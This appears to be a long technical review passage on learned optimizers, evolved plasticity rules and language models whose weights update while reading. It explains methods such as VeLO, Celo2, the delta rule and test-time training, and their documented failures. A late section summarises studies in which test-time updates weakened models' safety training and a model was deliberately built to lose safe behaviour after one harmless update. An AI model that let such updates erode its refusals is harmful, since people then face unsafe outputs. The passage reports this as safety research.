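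Evolution strategies, which Najarro and Risi used for their robots, handle the cliffs better, because averaging over many altered versions of θ in effect blurs the meta-loss. But they need a complete training run for every altered version before they can make one improvement. Persistent evolution strategies, the method of Vicol and colleagues, get around this by keeping N copies of the target network in training at once. For each copy i, the program draws a random perturbation ε, runs K steps with the optimizer set to θ + ε, and records the summed loss Lᵢ of that segment. It also adds ε to a running total ξᵢ of all the perturbations that the copy has experienced so far. The gradient estimate is

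ĝ = 1 / (N·σ²) · [ ξ₁·L₁ + … + ξ_N·L_N ]

where σ is the size of the perturbations. The program moves θ a little against ĝ, and every copy carries on from where it stopped. Multiplying by the running total, and not just by the latest ε, removes the short-sightedness. The loss in segment 5 depends partly on what earlier perturbations did to the weights in segments 1 to 4, and the total gives those perturbations their share of credit or blame. In practice the copies come in pairs with opposite perturbations, which cancels much of the noise.

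Vicol and colleagues proved that the estimate is correct on average for the blurred meta-loss. When they meta-trained an optimizer over 1,000 steps in segments of only 4, their method reached lower losses than ordinary evolution strategies on the same segments, and its results varied less between starting points. In practice, θ changes during the run, so each copy's weights partly reflect older versions of the optimizer. This introduces an error that the proof doesn't cover, but it stays small if the changes to θ are small. Like any estimate of this gradient, ĝ excludes losses after step T.

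### From a small recurrent network to VeLO

Andrychowicz and colleagues used a two-layer LSTM with 20 units per layer as the optimizer. It received one weight's gradient at a time and kept a separate memory for each weight. They meta-trained it to train a network with 20 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits in 100 steps, and it clearly beat Adam and other hand-designed optimizers with tuned learning rates. It stayed ahead when they let it run for 200 steps, doubled the number of hidden neurons or added a second layer. When they replaced the neurons' smooth activation function with the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, the optimizer no longer worked well. It still received the gradient of the same kind of loss, but the training dynamics had changed.

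One response was to meta-train on far more kinds of task. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip) to meta-train *VeLO* on tasks that included training image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers. In VeLO, a tiny network updates each weight, much as in the five steps above. An LSTM with 512 units sets that network's parameters, running once for each weight matrix or other block of weights. Its inputs are the current training loss, the fraction of training completed and summary statistics of the block.

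VeLO also departs from the usual meta-training. Its meta-loss is the training loss at the last step alone, and the researchers estimated the gradient with ordinary evolution strategies over complete runs. They found that using the last-step loss gave lower final losses than using the average loss over the run. A target network's loss may stall or even rise for part of the run, but the meta-objective doesn't penalize this because it includes only the last step.

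Metz and colleagues compared VeLO with Adam at its best learning rate on 83 fairly small tasks. They counted how many steps Adam needed to match the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. Adam needed more steps on every task, over four times as many on about half of them, and over 16 times as many on 14%.

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) reported an independent test that was much less favourable to VeLO. It compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers with default settings, on four larger workloads from a public benchmark. The benchmark measures how soon an optimizer reaches a target, and a score of 1 means it was the fastest on every workload. For training targets in a fixed amount of time, Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO 0.19. For targets on held-out data, VeLO scored 0.71, ahead of all five competitors. After a fixed number of steps, which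 is closer to what its meta-loss measured, VeLO had the lowest training loss on one of the four workloads.

VeLO therefore did best on a quantity it was not selected for, and worst on the one it was. Rezk and colleagues suggest that the two results are connected, because several of the target networks were overfitting and an optimizer that fit the training data less closely left them better on new data. They also dispute the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because the user must specify the number of training steps in advance. On one workload, VeLO reached the training target in time only when they set this number to 75% of the true value, and on another only when they used the true value. They tested only four workloads, but these differed more from VeLO's meta-training tasks than the original 83 did, so they are the better test of how well its training generalizes.

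### Celo2 and the state of play in 2026

*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) instead reduces the role of the learned part. Its optimizer needed 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training on four tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images. It outputs only a direction and no longer takes step-count inputs. The user chooses the step size and its schedule, as with AdamW. In a test on a small language model, dropping the magnitude output reduced the loss from 3.900 to 3.812.

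Celo2 then passes the proposed update through two fixed operations. The first comes from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024, and treats the update for a weight matrix as a whole. Such an update usually pushes strongly along a few directions and weakly along the rest. Orthonormalizing it makes the strengths roughly equal. The program scales the matrix down and then repeats a short calculation five times, which changes each strength s by

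s ← 3.4445·s − 4.7750·s³ + 2.0315·s⁵

If an update is nine times as strong along one direction as along another, the first operation changes the two strengths to about 0.70 and 0.75. The second operation divides the update by its root-mean-square size, so the typical change per weight equals the user's chosen step size. The learned network's output therefore cannot make the step larger than that, though the step can still be in a bad direction.

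With these restrictions, Celo2 trained a language model of 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than its meta-training tasks, and outperformed both AdamW and VeLO. On GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, the better of two Celo2 variants performed about as well as Muon, with a final loss of 3.35588 against Muon's 3.35636. The default variant reached 3.36785. Since Muon applies the same orthonormalization to plain momentum, much of Celo2's strength may come from this hand-designed step.

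By mid-2026, learned optimizers could beat AdamW in tuned comparisons and roughly match Muon. Huang and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 with more attention to long runs. Their version beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was still the best at 1.3 billion. On ImageNet, a standard image dataset, their version reached 76.4% accuracy with a vision transformer, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones.

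Results are also poorer without tuning. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) compared several optimizers on 12 small tasks. On average, VeLO did 4.5% better than Adam at its default settings, and Celo2 did 6.0% worse. The paper's own optimizer did 5.3% better, though Adam updated some of the models' layers on the language tasks. The step size is a likely reason for Celo2's result, because in experiments by Moudgil and colleagues its best value was 23 times larger for the smallest language model than for the largest.

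### What the gradient adds

For a connection in a simple layer, the gradient is

g = x · δ

where x is the activity of the sending neuron and δ is how quickly the loss would rise if the receiving neuron's total input rose. Hebb's rule uses x · y, with the receiving neuron's own activity y in place of δ. The formulas look alike, but y is available at the connection, while δ depends on the loss and on every layer between this neuron and the output.

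Under Oja's rule, the weight of the synapse that drives the wheel started at −0.1 and settled at −1, full speed in reverse. The rule has no input that indicates whether the goal is forward or reverse. An optimizer gets that information from the gradient of a loss. If the loss is half the squared distance from full speed forward (w = 1), the gradient is w − 1, or −1.1 at the start. Even plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 then brings the weight to 0.994 after 50 steps.

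For the same reason, a user can give a learned optimizer a new objective. Celo2 had only ever trained image classifiers, but it could train language models because the gradient it received came from the language model's loss. Najarro and Risi's walking rule can't be given a new objective this way, so someone would have to evolve another rule to make the robot turn left.

Receiving the gradient doesn't guarantee that the optimizer uses it well. In the five-step update, nothing forces d to have the same sign as g, and the ReLU failure shows that an optimizer can receive the right gradient and still train badly. Choi and colleagues tie the update more closely to the gradient by making it a weighted sum of past gradients, with the network outputting only the weights. The gradient also describes the loss at the current step, while the meta-loss covers the whole run, so the optimizer has to rely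 on what it learned in meta-training to balance the two.

Learned optimizers are only partly local. The small network runs once per weight and shares no hidden activity between weights, but the gradient it receives depends on the whole target network. The row and column averages, VeLO's LSTM and Celo2's orthonormalization add more information from other weights. Andrychowicz and colleagues contrasted learned optimizers with Bengio's early rules, which avoid backpropagation, by describing the work on those rules as "learning to learn without gradient descent by gradient descent".

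A gradient also requires a loss that can be computed while the rule is running. A loss is available during a training run, but may not be for a robot that has just damaged its leg. Training also normally ends before anyone uses the network, whereas a plasticity rule keeps changing the network during use.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers, a learned rule can also set the targets that the agent is trained towards. *disco rl* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), the web page for a paper in *Nature*, describes such a rule from Google DeepMind. Researchers normally write by hand the formulas that turn rewards into training targets for the agent's policy (its probabilities of taking each action) and for its predictions. Here a meta-trained network takes the agent's experience, including its rewards, as input and outputs the targets. Ordinary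 gradient descent then moves the agent towards them. Some of the predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, and the researchers found that these came to anticipate events such as large rewards.

According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the rule beat earlier hand-designed ones on Atari video games and also worked on other sets of games that were not part of its meta-training. A version meta-trained on a wider range of games was even stronger. The rule receives reward as an input, just as a learned optimizer receives the loss gradient. But the agent's weights are updated with the gradient of a loss that the rule itself defines through the targets it sets, so the agent pursues reward only as far as those targets reflect it.

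## Do language models contain update rules of this kind?

Some language models do contain such rules. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Most language models are Transformers, which keep their weights fixed in use. A Transformer stores a record of every earlier token, and its attention layers search the whole record for each new token, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. A fast-weight layer replaces this record with a matrix of fixed size, which it updates as it reads. As in Schmidhuber's 1992 design, slow weights control the updates.

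### The delta rule

For each token, the slow weights compute a key k, a value v and a writing strength β. The key works like a label on a drawer, and the value is what goes into it. The slow weights also compute a query q, and the layer outputs S·q, where S is the matrix of fast weights. The simplest way to store a pair is Hebbian:

S ← S + v·kᵀ

Here v·kᵀ is the table of every number in v multiplied by every number in k. If the same key later arrives with a new value, this rule adds the new value to the old one, and the matrix returns their sum. Many recent layers avoid this with the delta rule, the formula that evolution sometimes found in Chalmers's experiment:

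S ← S + β·(v − S·k)·kᵀ

S·k is what the matrix currently returns for the key, so the rule writes only the difference between that and the new value.

As a small example, let each key have two components, each value be a single number, and β be 1. S is then a row of two numbers, both starting at zero.

| Token | Key | New value | Returned before writing | S after writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | (3, 0) |
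| 2 | (0, 1) | 5 | 0 | (3, 5) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 7 | 3 | (7, 5) |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 8.2 | (2.68, −0.76) |

The third token replaces the 3 with a 7 and leaves the 5 unchanged, because the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal (at right angles). The Hebbian rule would have added the 7 to the 3, giving 10. The fourth key overlaps with both of the others, so storing a 1 there changes the value returned for (1, 0) from 7 to 2.68. Two-component keys allow only two orthogonal directions, and 128-component keys allow 128, so in a long text later writes are bound to disturb some earlier ones.

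Exact replacement also depends on the length of the key. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition as β = 1/‖k‖², where ‖k‖ is the key's length. With β = 1 and a key of length 2, each write multiplies the error for that key by −3. The paper's own rules divide the writing strength by the squared length, which guarantees a write never increases the error on the pair it is storing. The guarantee doesn't cover the total error over a sequence.

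As in differentiable plasticity, people chose the formula, and gradient descent through the updates tunes what goes into it. A lifetime is one sequence of text. The meta-objective is usually next-token prediction accuracy over that sequence, and the length of the training sequences sets the training horizon.

### Taking a gradient step while reading

The delta rule is also a single step of gradient descent, with step size β, on the inner loss ½‖S·k − v‖². Test-time training generalises this to

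W ← W − η·∇ℓ(W)

where W can be all the weights of a small neural network and ℓ can be any loss that the program can compute from the text itself. One well-known design of this type is Titans, by Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni, which adds explicit mechanisms for retaining information. In Titans and many related designs, the inner loss measures how well each layer recovers values from keys. Getting better at that does not necessarily make the model better at predicting text.

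Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, make the inner loss next-token prediction itself. Write ℓ(t) for the error in predicting token t and W(0) for the starting weights. Ordinary training would minimise the average of ℓ(t) with the weights held at W(0). Their outer loop instead minimises

L = the average over t of ℓ(t), computed with W(t−1)

where W(t−1) is what the inner loop has made of the weights by that point. Backpropagation runs through the inner updates and finds starting weights from which those updates help. In a small test on sequences of 128 tokens, Tandon and colleagues removed a Transformer's attention layers, so that it could remember earlier tokens only by updating its weights. With ordinarily trained starting weights, updating barely improved the predictions. With meta-trained ones, the model did almost as well as a Transformer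 with full attention.

The large version has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 164 billion tokens. Its attention covers only the latest 8,000 or so tokens, and it takes one gradient step per thousand tokens. These steps change only the MLP layers (the feed-forward layers between the attention layers) in the last quarter of the network. Each block in that quarter also has a second MLP, which the steps leave unchanged to protect knowledge from pre-training.

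This model predicted text slightly better than full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens. The predictions of Gated DeltaNet, which combines the delta rule with a decay, did not keep up with those of full attention as the texts grew longer. At 128,000 tokens, the updating model also read the text 2.7 times as fast as full attention. But it compresses what it reads and so loses detail. When the task was to find a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens, full attention succeeded 99% of the time and the updating model 6%.

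The model also trains on its own writing, taking another gradient step after about every thousand tokens it generates. Tandon and colleagues tested this over about 8,000 generated tokens, or roughly eight steps. A separate language model assigned the text higher probability than text from the full-attention model, and the roughly 20 samples they read looked reasonable. Eight steps are too few to show whether the process stays stable over a long session.

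*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (Hwang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same feedback. A fast-weight model usually updates its memory on real text during training, but in use it also updates on its own output, so small errors can compound. The paper's method, ReFINE, picks points where the model's predictions are uncertain and has it generate a few tokens. It then rewards the model when its internal states resemble those produced by the real continuation. On 12 long-text tasks, the average score of a 760-million-parameter model rose to 16.9 with ReFINE, compared with 13.5 after ordinary further training. The average for a 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule, rose to 17.0, compared with 15.7.

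Hwang and colleagues also measured the difference between the DeltaNet's memory after its own answer and its memory after the reference answer. ReFINE reduced this difference on two summarisation tasks. But the measure only compares the two memories with each other, so it wouldn't detect a drift shared by both.

As a meta-objective, next-token prediction also gives little reward for remembering a fact that the following text never uses. In *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, Kim and Kothari (2026) added questions about facts that appeared at least 4,096 tokens and 16 changes of state earlier. On a test of reasoning over long texts, the 760-million-parameter model improved from 25.6% to 31.1%. The DeltaNet's gain, from 21.2% to 22.5%, was small enough to be chance. Kim and Kothari acknowledge that practice at answering questions, rather than the delay, may account for some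 of the benefit.

### Adding fast weights to an existing model

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, avoid training a new model from scratch. They take the last matrix in some of a finished model's MLP layers and let it change during use. For each chunk of text, the update is

W ← W + η·V̂ᵀ·Z

where Z holds the activities entering the matrix and V̂ holds targets built from nearby tokens, including upcoming ones that the model has already read. This is a Hebbian write with no error term and no decay. Its inner loss is the negative of the match between output and target, which a larger W can always reduce further, so nothing in the formula tells the matrix to stop growing.

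Feng and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, about 35 billion tokens of further training, with and without these updates. On RULER, a set of retrieval and related tasks in long texts, the updates raised accuracy from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000 tokens. At 256,000 tokens, twice the longest training length, they raised it from 41.7% to 43.9%. Accuracy fell by about 33 points between the two lengths with or without the updates, so the update rule doesn't explain most of the fall. Feng and colleagues also found gains from the updates in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

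Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, changed the target to the model's own internal state at the next position. They compared the two methods on four models, with average RULER accuracy over texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens:

| Model | As released | Further training only | In-Place updates | Next-position target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
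| Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 71.4 |

In-Place updates left every model worse than its released version, but on the three larger models further training alone lowered performance about as much. The training, at 2 billion tokens for Qwen3-4B, was also much shorter than in Feng and colleagues' experiment. The table is therefore weak evidence that In-Place updates are harmful in themselves.

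The new target doesn't explain the whole improvement either. When answering a question, the method of Ouyang and colleagues solves a regression over the prompt instead of adding up Hebbian writes. The regression corrects for directions that occur often among the keys. When they kept the target but replaced the regression with one large Hebbian write, Llama's score fell sharply to 12.6, because a few frequent directions dominated the result. Many small writes of the same form had been stable during training, so how much a rule writes at once can matter as much as its formula.

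Updates from irrelevant text can also lower accuracy. In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested In-Place updates on questions about chat histories of about 115,000 tokens. The updates raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy only from 33.4% to 33.6%, and lowered Qwen3-4B's from 27.2% to 25.4%. In a separate experiment, they used the known location of each answer to vary the strength of the updates by passage. Stronger updates from the passages with the answer raised Llama's accuracy to 37.8%, while stronger updates from the other passages lowered it to 29.6%.

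Their remedy scales each chunk's write by how strongly the model's internal states there predict the words of the question. The average strength stays about the same, and each write is capped at ten times the normal strength. This brought Llama to 37.4% (34.6% without the cap) and Qwen to 28.8%. The question must be available before the write, so the method can't choose what to keep for questions not yet asked.

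### Pulling the weights back towards an anchor

A more direct way to limit change is to tie the fast weights to a reference point. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training*, do this in a model that reconstructs moving scenes from images, not in a language model. After each ordinary update has produced weights W′, a second step pulls them back:

W ← W′ − λ·F·(W′ − W*)

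W* is the anchor, λ sets the overall strength of the pull, and F is larger for weights that recent updates have changed a lot. The anchor can stay at the starting weights or be a slow running average of the fast weights.

With four updates per scene, image quality was 26.9 decibels without the pull, 28.3 with a fixed anchor and 29.9 with a slowly moving one. The pull raised error on the training data, which suggests that the unrestrained updates had been overfitting. The moving anchor is not the safest for long use, though, because it slows drift but can itself move far from the starting weights over enough updates.

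The number and size of the updates also affected the score. A model trained with one large update per scene scored 27.0 when tested the same way, but 22.0 when the same material was split into four smaller updates, even with the moving anchor in place.

### What happens at the end of a sequence

All of these designs treat each sequence as a separate lifetime. Feng and colleagues restore the pre-trained weights at every document boundary, so information from one document can't carry over to the next. Ouyang and colleagues restore them after each answer. Wu and colleagues start each input from the stored model's weights, and Tandon and colleagues start each sequence from W(0). In Zhang and colleagues' rules, the matrix starts at zero. The memories in the models Hwang and colleagues used are specific to one sequence, and Ma and colleagues' model adapts to each scene separately.

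A reset limits how far changes can accumulate and returns the model to weights that developers have been able to test. At one gradient step per thousand tokens, a text of 128,000 tokens allows about 128 steps. But the limit loosens as the sequence gets longer, and an assistant that works on one project for months may never reach a natural boundary. There is also pressure to remove resets. Feng and colleagues present their work as a step towards models that keep learning, and Tandon and colleagues point to an earlier robot-control experiment in which updating without resets gave a much larger improvement.

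### Do refusals and instructions survive the updates?

There is very little direct evidence. The experiments above measure prediction, retrieval, question answering and image quality, and many use base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues did test general knowledge and common sense, and average scores changed by less than one point. But they tested the trained models under standard conditions, so the results mainly show the effect of the further training, not what happens after a long prompt has rewritten the weights.

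The closest test is *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026), which trained several open-weight models on the user's prompt before they answered, using self-supervised updates and no harmful training data. The average success rate of attempts to get around the models' safety training rose from 4% to 17%, on a measure that allows ten tries. The updates used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, rather than a built-in fast-weight layer. It is unclear whether an outer loop that prepared the models for such updates would have made them more robust, since next-token prediction contains no term for refusing.

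*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) shows that testing a model before it is updated guarantees little about its behaviour afterwards. The researchers deliberately trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to lose its safe behaviour after a single gradient update on harmless data. The damage persisted through hundreds of further updates, including updates on harmless data not used in that training. Because the model was built to fail and was updated by ordinary fine-tuning, the result doesn't show how often fast-weight models fail this way. No published experiment appears to have run a model with meta-trained fast weights through a long session and then checked whether it still refuses the requests it refused at the start.

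## Which failures have been documented?

Small plastic networks take little compute to run for a long time, and researchers have run several of them far longer than any language model with fast weights. Some stopped working almost as soon as they passed the training horizon, while others kept working for as long as anyone tested them. Learned optimizers have similar trouble on long training runs and unfamiliar tasks. Sometimes the outer loop itself fails, producing a poor rule or one that does not adapt at all.

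### Running past the training horizon

In the cart-pole task, a network pushes a cart left or right to keep the pole standing on it from falling. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Stable Lifelong Learning*, evolved plastic networks for this task with training horizons from 100 to 3,000 steps, or 2 to 60 seconds of simulated time. They then removed the time limit and recorded when each network dropped the pole. They chose cart-pole partly because fixed weights are enough to solve it. To keep working over long periods, a plastic network must also be able to avoid disrupting a solution that already works.

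Some of the networks were feedforward, meaning that information passed through them in one direction only, and others were recurrent. For each type, Schmidgall and Hays plotted the average lifespan against the training horizon and fitted a straight line. The slope is the number of extra steps of balancing for each extra step of horizon:

| Network | ABCD rule | Oja's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 14.78 | 1.44 |
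| Recurrent | 1.29 | 1.04 |

If the fitted lines pass close to zero, a feedforward ABCD network with a 60-second horizon would keep the pole up for about 15 minutes, and a recurrent network with Oja's rule for about 62 seconds. Networks with longer horizons kept the pole up for longer, but even with a horizon of 3,000 steps, none could balance it indefinitely.

The second test used the four-legged robot and the ABCD rule of Najarro and Risi, in a different physics simulator and without injuries. Schmidgall and Hays showed results for three networks, with horizons of 250, 500 and 1,000 steps. Each gained reward only until it reached its own horizon. The robot with the 250-step horizon then lost reward because it flipped onto its back and moved its legs without getting anywhere. The reward of the other two levelled off. Three networks are too few to show how often this happens, but the match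 between each network's failure and its own horizon is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Unbounded weights are one possible cause. For the robot, Schmidgall and Hays say they used the same parameters and algorithm as Najarro and Risi, who left their robots' weights unbounded. Schmidgall and Hays's ABCD equation also has no normalization (rescaling that keeps weights within a fixed range). Najarro and Risi suggested that the evolved coefficients, which roughly follow a bell curve, might keep the weights from reaching extreme values. Positive and negative drifts could partly cancel in a neuron's total input, but each weight could still drift.

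Drift could produce failures that follow the horizon. Suppose a connection works as long as its weight stays between 0 and 1, and the constant D pushes the weight up from 0 by a fixed amount at every step. With a horizon of 250 steps, drift of up to 0.004 per step does not affect the score. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, the limit is 0.001. Reducing the drift further would not improve the score, so the outer loop does not select for it, and the lifespan grows in proportion to the horizon. Schmidgall and Hays plotted lifespans and rewards, not weights, so this explanation remains a guess.

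Growing weights probably aren't the whole explanation, because the networks with Oja's rule failed sooner than those with the ABCD rule, even though Oja's rule restrains weights and the version in this experiment had an extra decay term. A bounded weight can still settle at the wrong value, as the synapse that drove the wheel in reverse did. The evolved learning rates may also have been large enough to make Oja's rule overshoot. Repeating the experiment with normalized weights would help separate these explanations. *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks* identifies diverging weights as a cause of instability in Hebbian networks and uses normalization as the remedy.

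Schmidgall and Hays found a different remedy in spiking neurons. Like nerve cells, they add up their inputs, send an all-or-nothing signal when the total crosses a threshold, and then reset. Every kind of spiking network they tried on cart-pole could balance the pole indefinitely once its training horizon exceeded about 400 steps. The longest test lasted 10 million steps, more than two days of simulated time. Some of these networks used Oja's rule, and others used spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order reverses.

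The robot results were less decisive. Spiking networks earned slightly less reward than ordinary ones within the horizon but continued to earn reward after it. Their progress gradually slowed with a horizon of 250 steps, was steady until about step 2,000 and then slowed with a horizon of 500, and remained steady throughout the test with a horizon of 1,000. It is also unclear which property of the spiking networks helped. Their plasticity rules used either activity averaged over several steps or slowly fading records of past spikes, so the smoothing may have mattered as much as the spikes.

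### A plastic network that needs no reset

Ordinary neurons can also support a rule that keeps working indefinitely, at least on a memory task. Tyulmankov, Yang and Abbott (2022), in *Meta-learning synaptic plasticity and memory addressing for continual familiarity detection*, gave a network a continuous stream of random patterns of +1s and −1s. For each pattern, the network had to report whether it had appeared before. In any one stream, repeats always came a fixed number of steps, R, after the original. With x for the pattern and h for the activity of the hidden neurons, the network computes

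h(t) = σ( [W + A(t)] · x(t) + b )

A(t+1) = λ · A(t) + η · h(t) · x(t)ᵀ

The function σ keeps activity between 0 and 1. W and b stay fixed during a lifetime, and A is the plastic part of the weights. Gradient descent through the lifetime sets W, b, the decay factor λ (between 0 and 1), the learning rate η and the output weights.

A network meta-trained with R = 5 was almost perfect at an interval of 5 and correct about 80% of the time at an interval of 20. Its accuracy did not depend on the length of the stream, even though every stream in meta-training was finite.

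The decay explains much of this. As in differentiable plasticity, it keeps the weights bounded, and here no entry of A can exceed |η| / (1 − λ) in size. Old writes fade as new ones arrive, so after an initial period the network is in much the same condition at step 100,000 as at step 1,000. A stored pattern keeps its form and only becomes fainter, by a factor of λ at each step, so the network can use the same test for recent and older patterns. A model fitted to one trained network gave a λ of about 0.986, which leaves 75% of a trace after 20 steps and 24% after 100.

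Tyulmankov and colleagues compared this network with a fixed-weight LSTM. An LSTM meta-trained with R = 3 worked at that interval and failed at others. One trained on intervals of 3 and 6 handled intervals in between but not much shorter or longer ones. They explain that an LSTM's record of a pattern can change arbitrarily from step to step, and meta-training only requires it to be usable when the repeat is due. The plastic network's meta-objective also didn't test recall at other intervals, but its formula allowed stored patterns to change only by fading.

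Outer-loop training often arrived at a negative η, which makes the plasticity rule anti-Hebbian. Networks with a negative η could recognise repeats over much longer intervals. In these networks, a familiar pattern produces almost no activity in the hidden layer, so it barely changes the weights and overwrites little of what the network has stored.

The same experiments measured forgetting. Rafal Bogacz and Malcolm Brown had designed a familiarity network by hand in 2003, with separate phases for learning and testing. On the continuous task, a version with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons was nearly perfect until it had seen about 100 patterns. Its accuracy then fell rapidly below chance as it began to report familiar patterns as new, and it could not store more patterns unless its weights were reset.

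The meta-learned network forgets gradually instead. Tyulmankov and colleagues defined its capacity as the longest interval at which it was at least 99% accurate, and found that this was roughly

R_max ≈ 0.10 · (N · d)^0.79

for d inputs and N hidden neurons. With 100 of each, the formula gives about 145 steps. The decay that prevents a collapse also guarantees that the network eventually loses every pattern that doesn't recur. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the objective. It is harmless if only recent patterns matter, but not if the network must remember something it saw once at the start.

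The task is also easy in an important respect, because the network's answers don't affect the patterns that come next. On a robot, a small change in the weights alters the movement, which alters the next sensor readings and therefore the next weight change. The familiarity network is therefore good evidence that a plastic memory can run without resets, but weaker evidence for a plastic controller. Recurrent networks are closer to the robot case, because their activity feeds back on itself. *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules* (2025) reports simple rules that stabilised recurrent spiking networks, and others that let such networks tell a familiar stimulus from a new one after a break.

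### VeLO on long runs and large models

The paper that introduced VeLO has a long section on VeLO's failures. Metz and colleagues set a high standard, counting as a failure any task on which VeLO did not keep up with a tuned hand-designed optimizer.

VeLO's meta-training began with runs of up to 20,000 steps and continued with runs of up to 200,000. As a run approached and passed 200,000 steps, VeLO performed worse relative to hand-designed optimizers. The clearest case was a network that predicts the energy of crystals. VeLO achieved a better result in 46,000 steps than a tuned version of Adam did in 184,000, but VeLO runs of 200,000 steps or more gave worse results in absolute terms as well as relative to Adam.

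Continuing a finished run causes a different problem. VeLO usually lowers the loss sharply just before the planned end of training. One of its inputs is the fraction of training completed, and if the user lets the step count run past the planned end, this fraction rises above 1, which never happened in meta-training. Metz and colleagues compared ways to continue training on 620 tasks, splitting each task's 20,000 steps between two VeLO runs. Letting the step count keep rising was the worst option on 52% of the tasks. Resetting the optimizer completely often made the loss jump and then only partly recover. The loss also jumped when VeLO took over a network that another optimizer had partly trained, probably because every run in meta-training had started from random weights.

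The best fix was to keep the optimizer's internal state and raise the planned total to the combined length of both runs. This removed much of the damage: a single uninterrupted run still did better on 54% of the tasks, but that is close to an even split. Users can apply the fix only if they know the problem exists.

When VeLO trained a language model with 100 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, many runs diverged. Metz and colleagues traced this to activations that grew too large for the computer to represent precisely enough, probably because the weights were growing too. Adding weight decay with a coefficient of one millionth stabilised training but gave users another setting to choose. VeLO then did better than Adafactor, a hand-designed optimizer that had been tuned, with small batches but worse with very large ones. STAR, another learned optimizer from 2022, has weight decay built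 in.

Even with weight decay, VeLO was unstable when training a model with 8 billion parameters. In the single reported run, it made less progress per step than an untuned Adafactor, although its batches were four times larger. VeLO generally began to fall behind at about 500 million parameters, and only a few of its meta-training tasks had even 5% as many parameters.

A learned optimizer can perform poorly without becoming unstable. Metz and colleagues also used VeLO to train a controller for a simulated four-legged robot, although VeLO's meta-training had included no reinforcement learning. With one standard training method, the robot learned to walk but earned considerably less reward than with Adam. With evolution strategies, it learned only to stand still. Checking whether weights or updates exceeded a size limit would not have detected this failure.

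### Overfitting to the meta-training tasks

More meta-training can make a learned optimizer worse on other tasks. In the study that introduced the 197-parameter design, Metz and colleagues meta-trained an optimizer on a single task, in which a small network learned to classify pictures of clothing in 2,000 steps. During meta-training, they repeatedly tested it on a second task with a different network and different images. At first the optimizer improved on both tasks and beat tuned hand-designed optimizers on each. Later it kept improving on the clothing task but got worse on the other. Both meta-training runs that they plotted showed this pattern.

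Hand-designed optimizers can overfit in this way too. Metz and colleagues tried increasing numbers of random settings for a variant of Adam and kept those that worked best on the clothing task. As the search grew, the selected settings eventually did worse on two of four other tasks. The problem therefore comes partly from selecting on one task, though a neural network has many more parameters that can adapt to it. Across the learned optimizers, transfer depended more on the details of meta-training than on the optimizer's design.

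This matches Chalmers's result, in which rules evolved on one task were barely better than guessing on others. Meta-training on a wider range of tasks is the natural remedy, and VeLO's success on many small tasks suggests that it helps. Testing on separate tasks during meta-training would also show when to stop. The outer loop's own score can't show this, because it keeps improving while transfer gets worse.

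### Errors that accumulate, and ELO

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues offered an explanation of why learned optimizers fail late in a run. Let ε(n) be the error in the optimizer's update at step n. By a later step m, the target network's weights differ from the ideal ones by roughly

C(0,m) · ε(0) + C(1,m) · ε(1) + … + C(m−1,m) · ε(m−1)

where C(n,m) describes how much the error from step n has grown or shrunk by step m. Late steps carry the accumulated effect of all earlier errors, but they receive the least attention in meta-training, because every run starts again from random weights. A common scheme draws the length of each run between 100 and 2,000 steps and favours short runs. Under this scheme, every run covers the first 100 steps, only about 23% get past step 1,000, and none gets past step 2,000.

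The efficient long-horizon learning (ELO) method changes where the runs begin. After each run, the program saves the complete state at the step with the lowest loss, beyond which training stalled or diverged. The next run resumes from that state with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise starts from random weights. Each run is still short, but a chain of resumed runs can reach much later steps. In a test of different resume probabilities, the latest step reached was 5,153 with a probability of 0.1 and 91,221 with 0.9.

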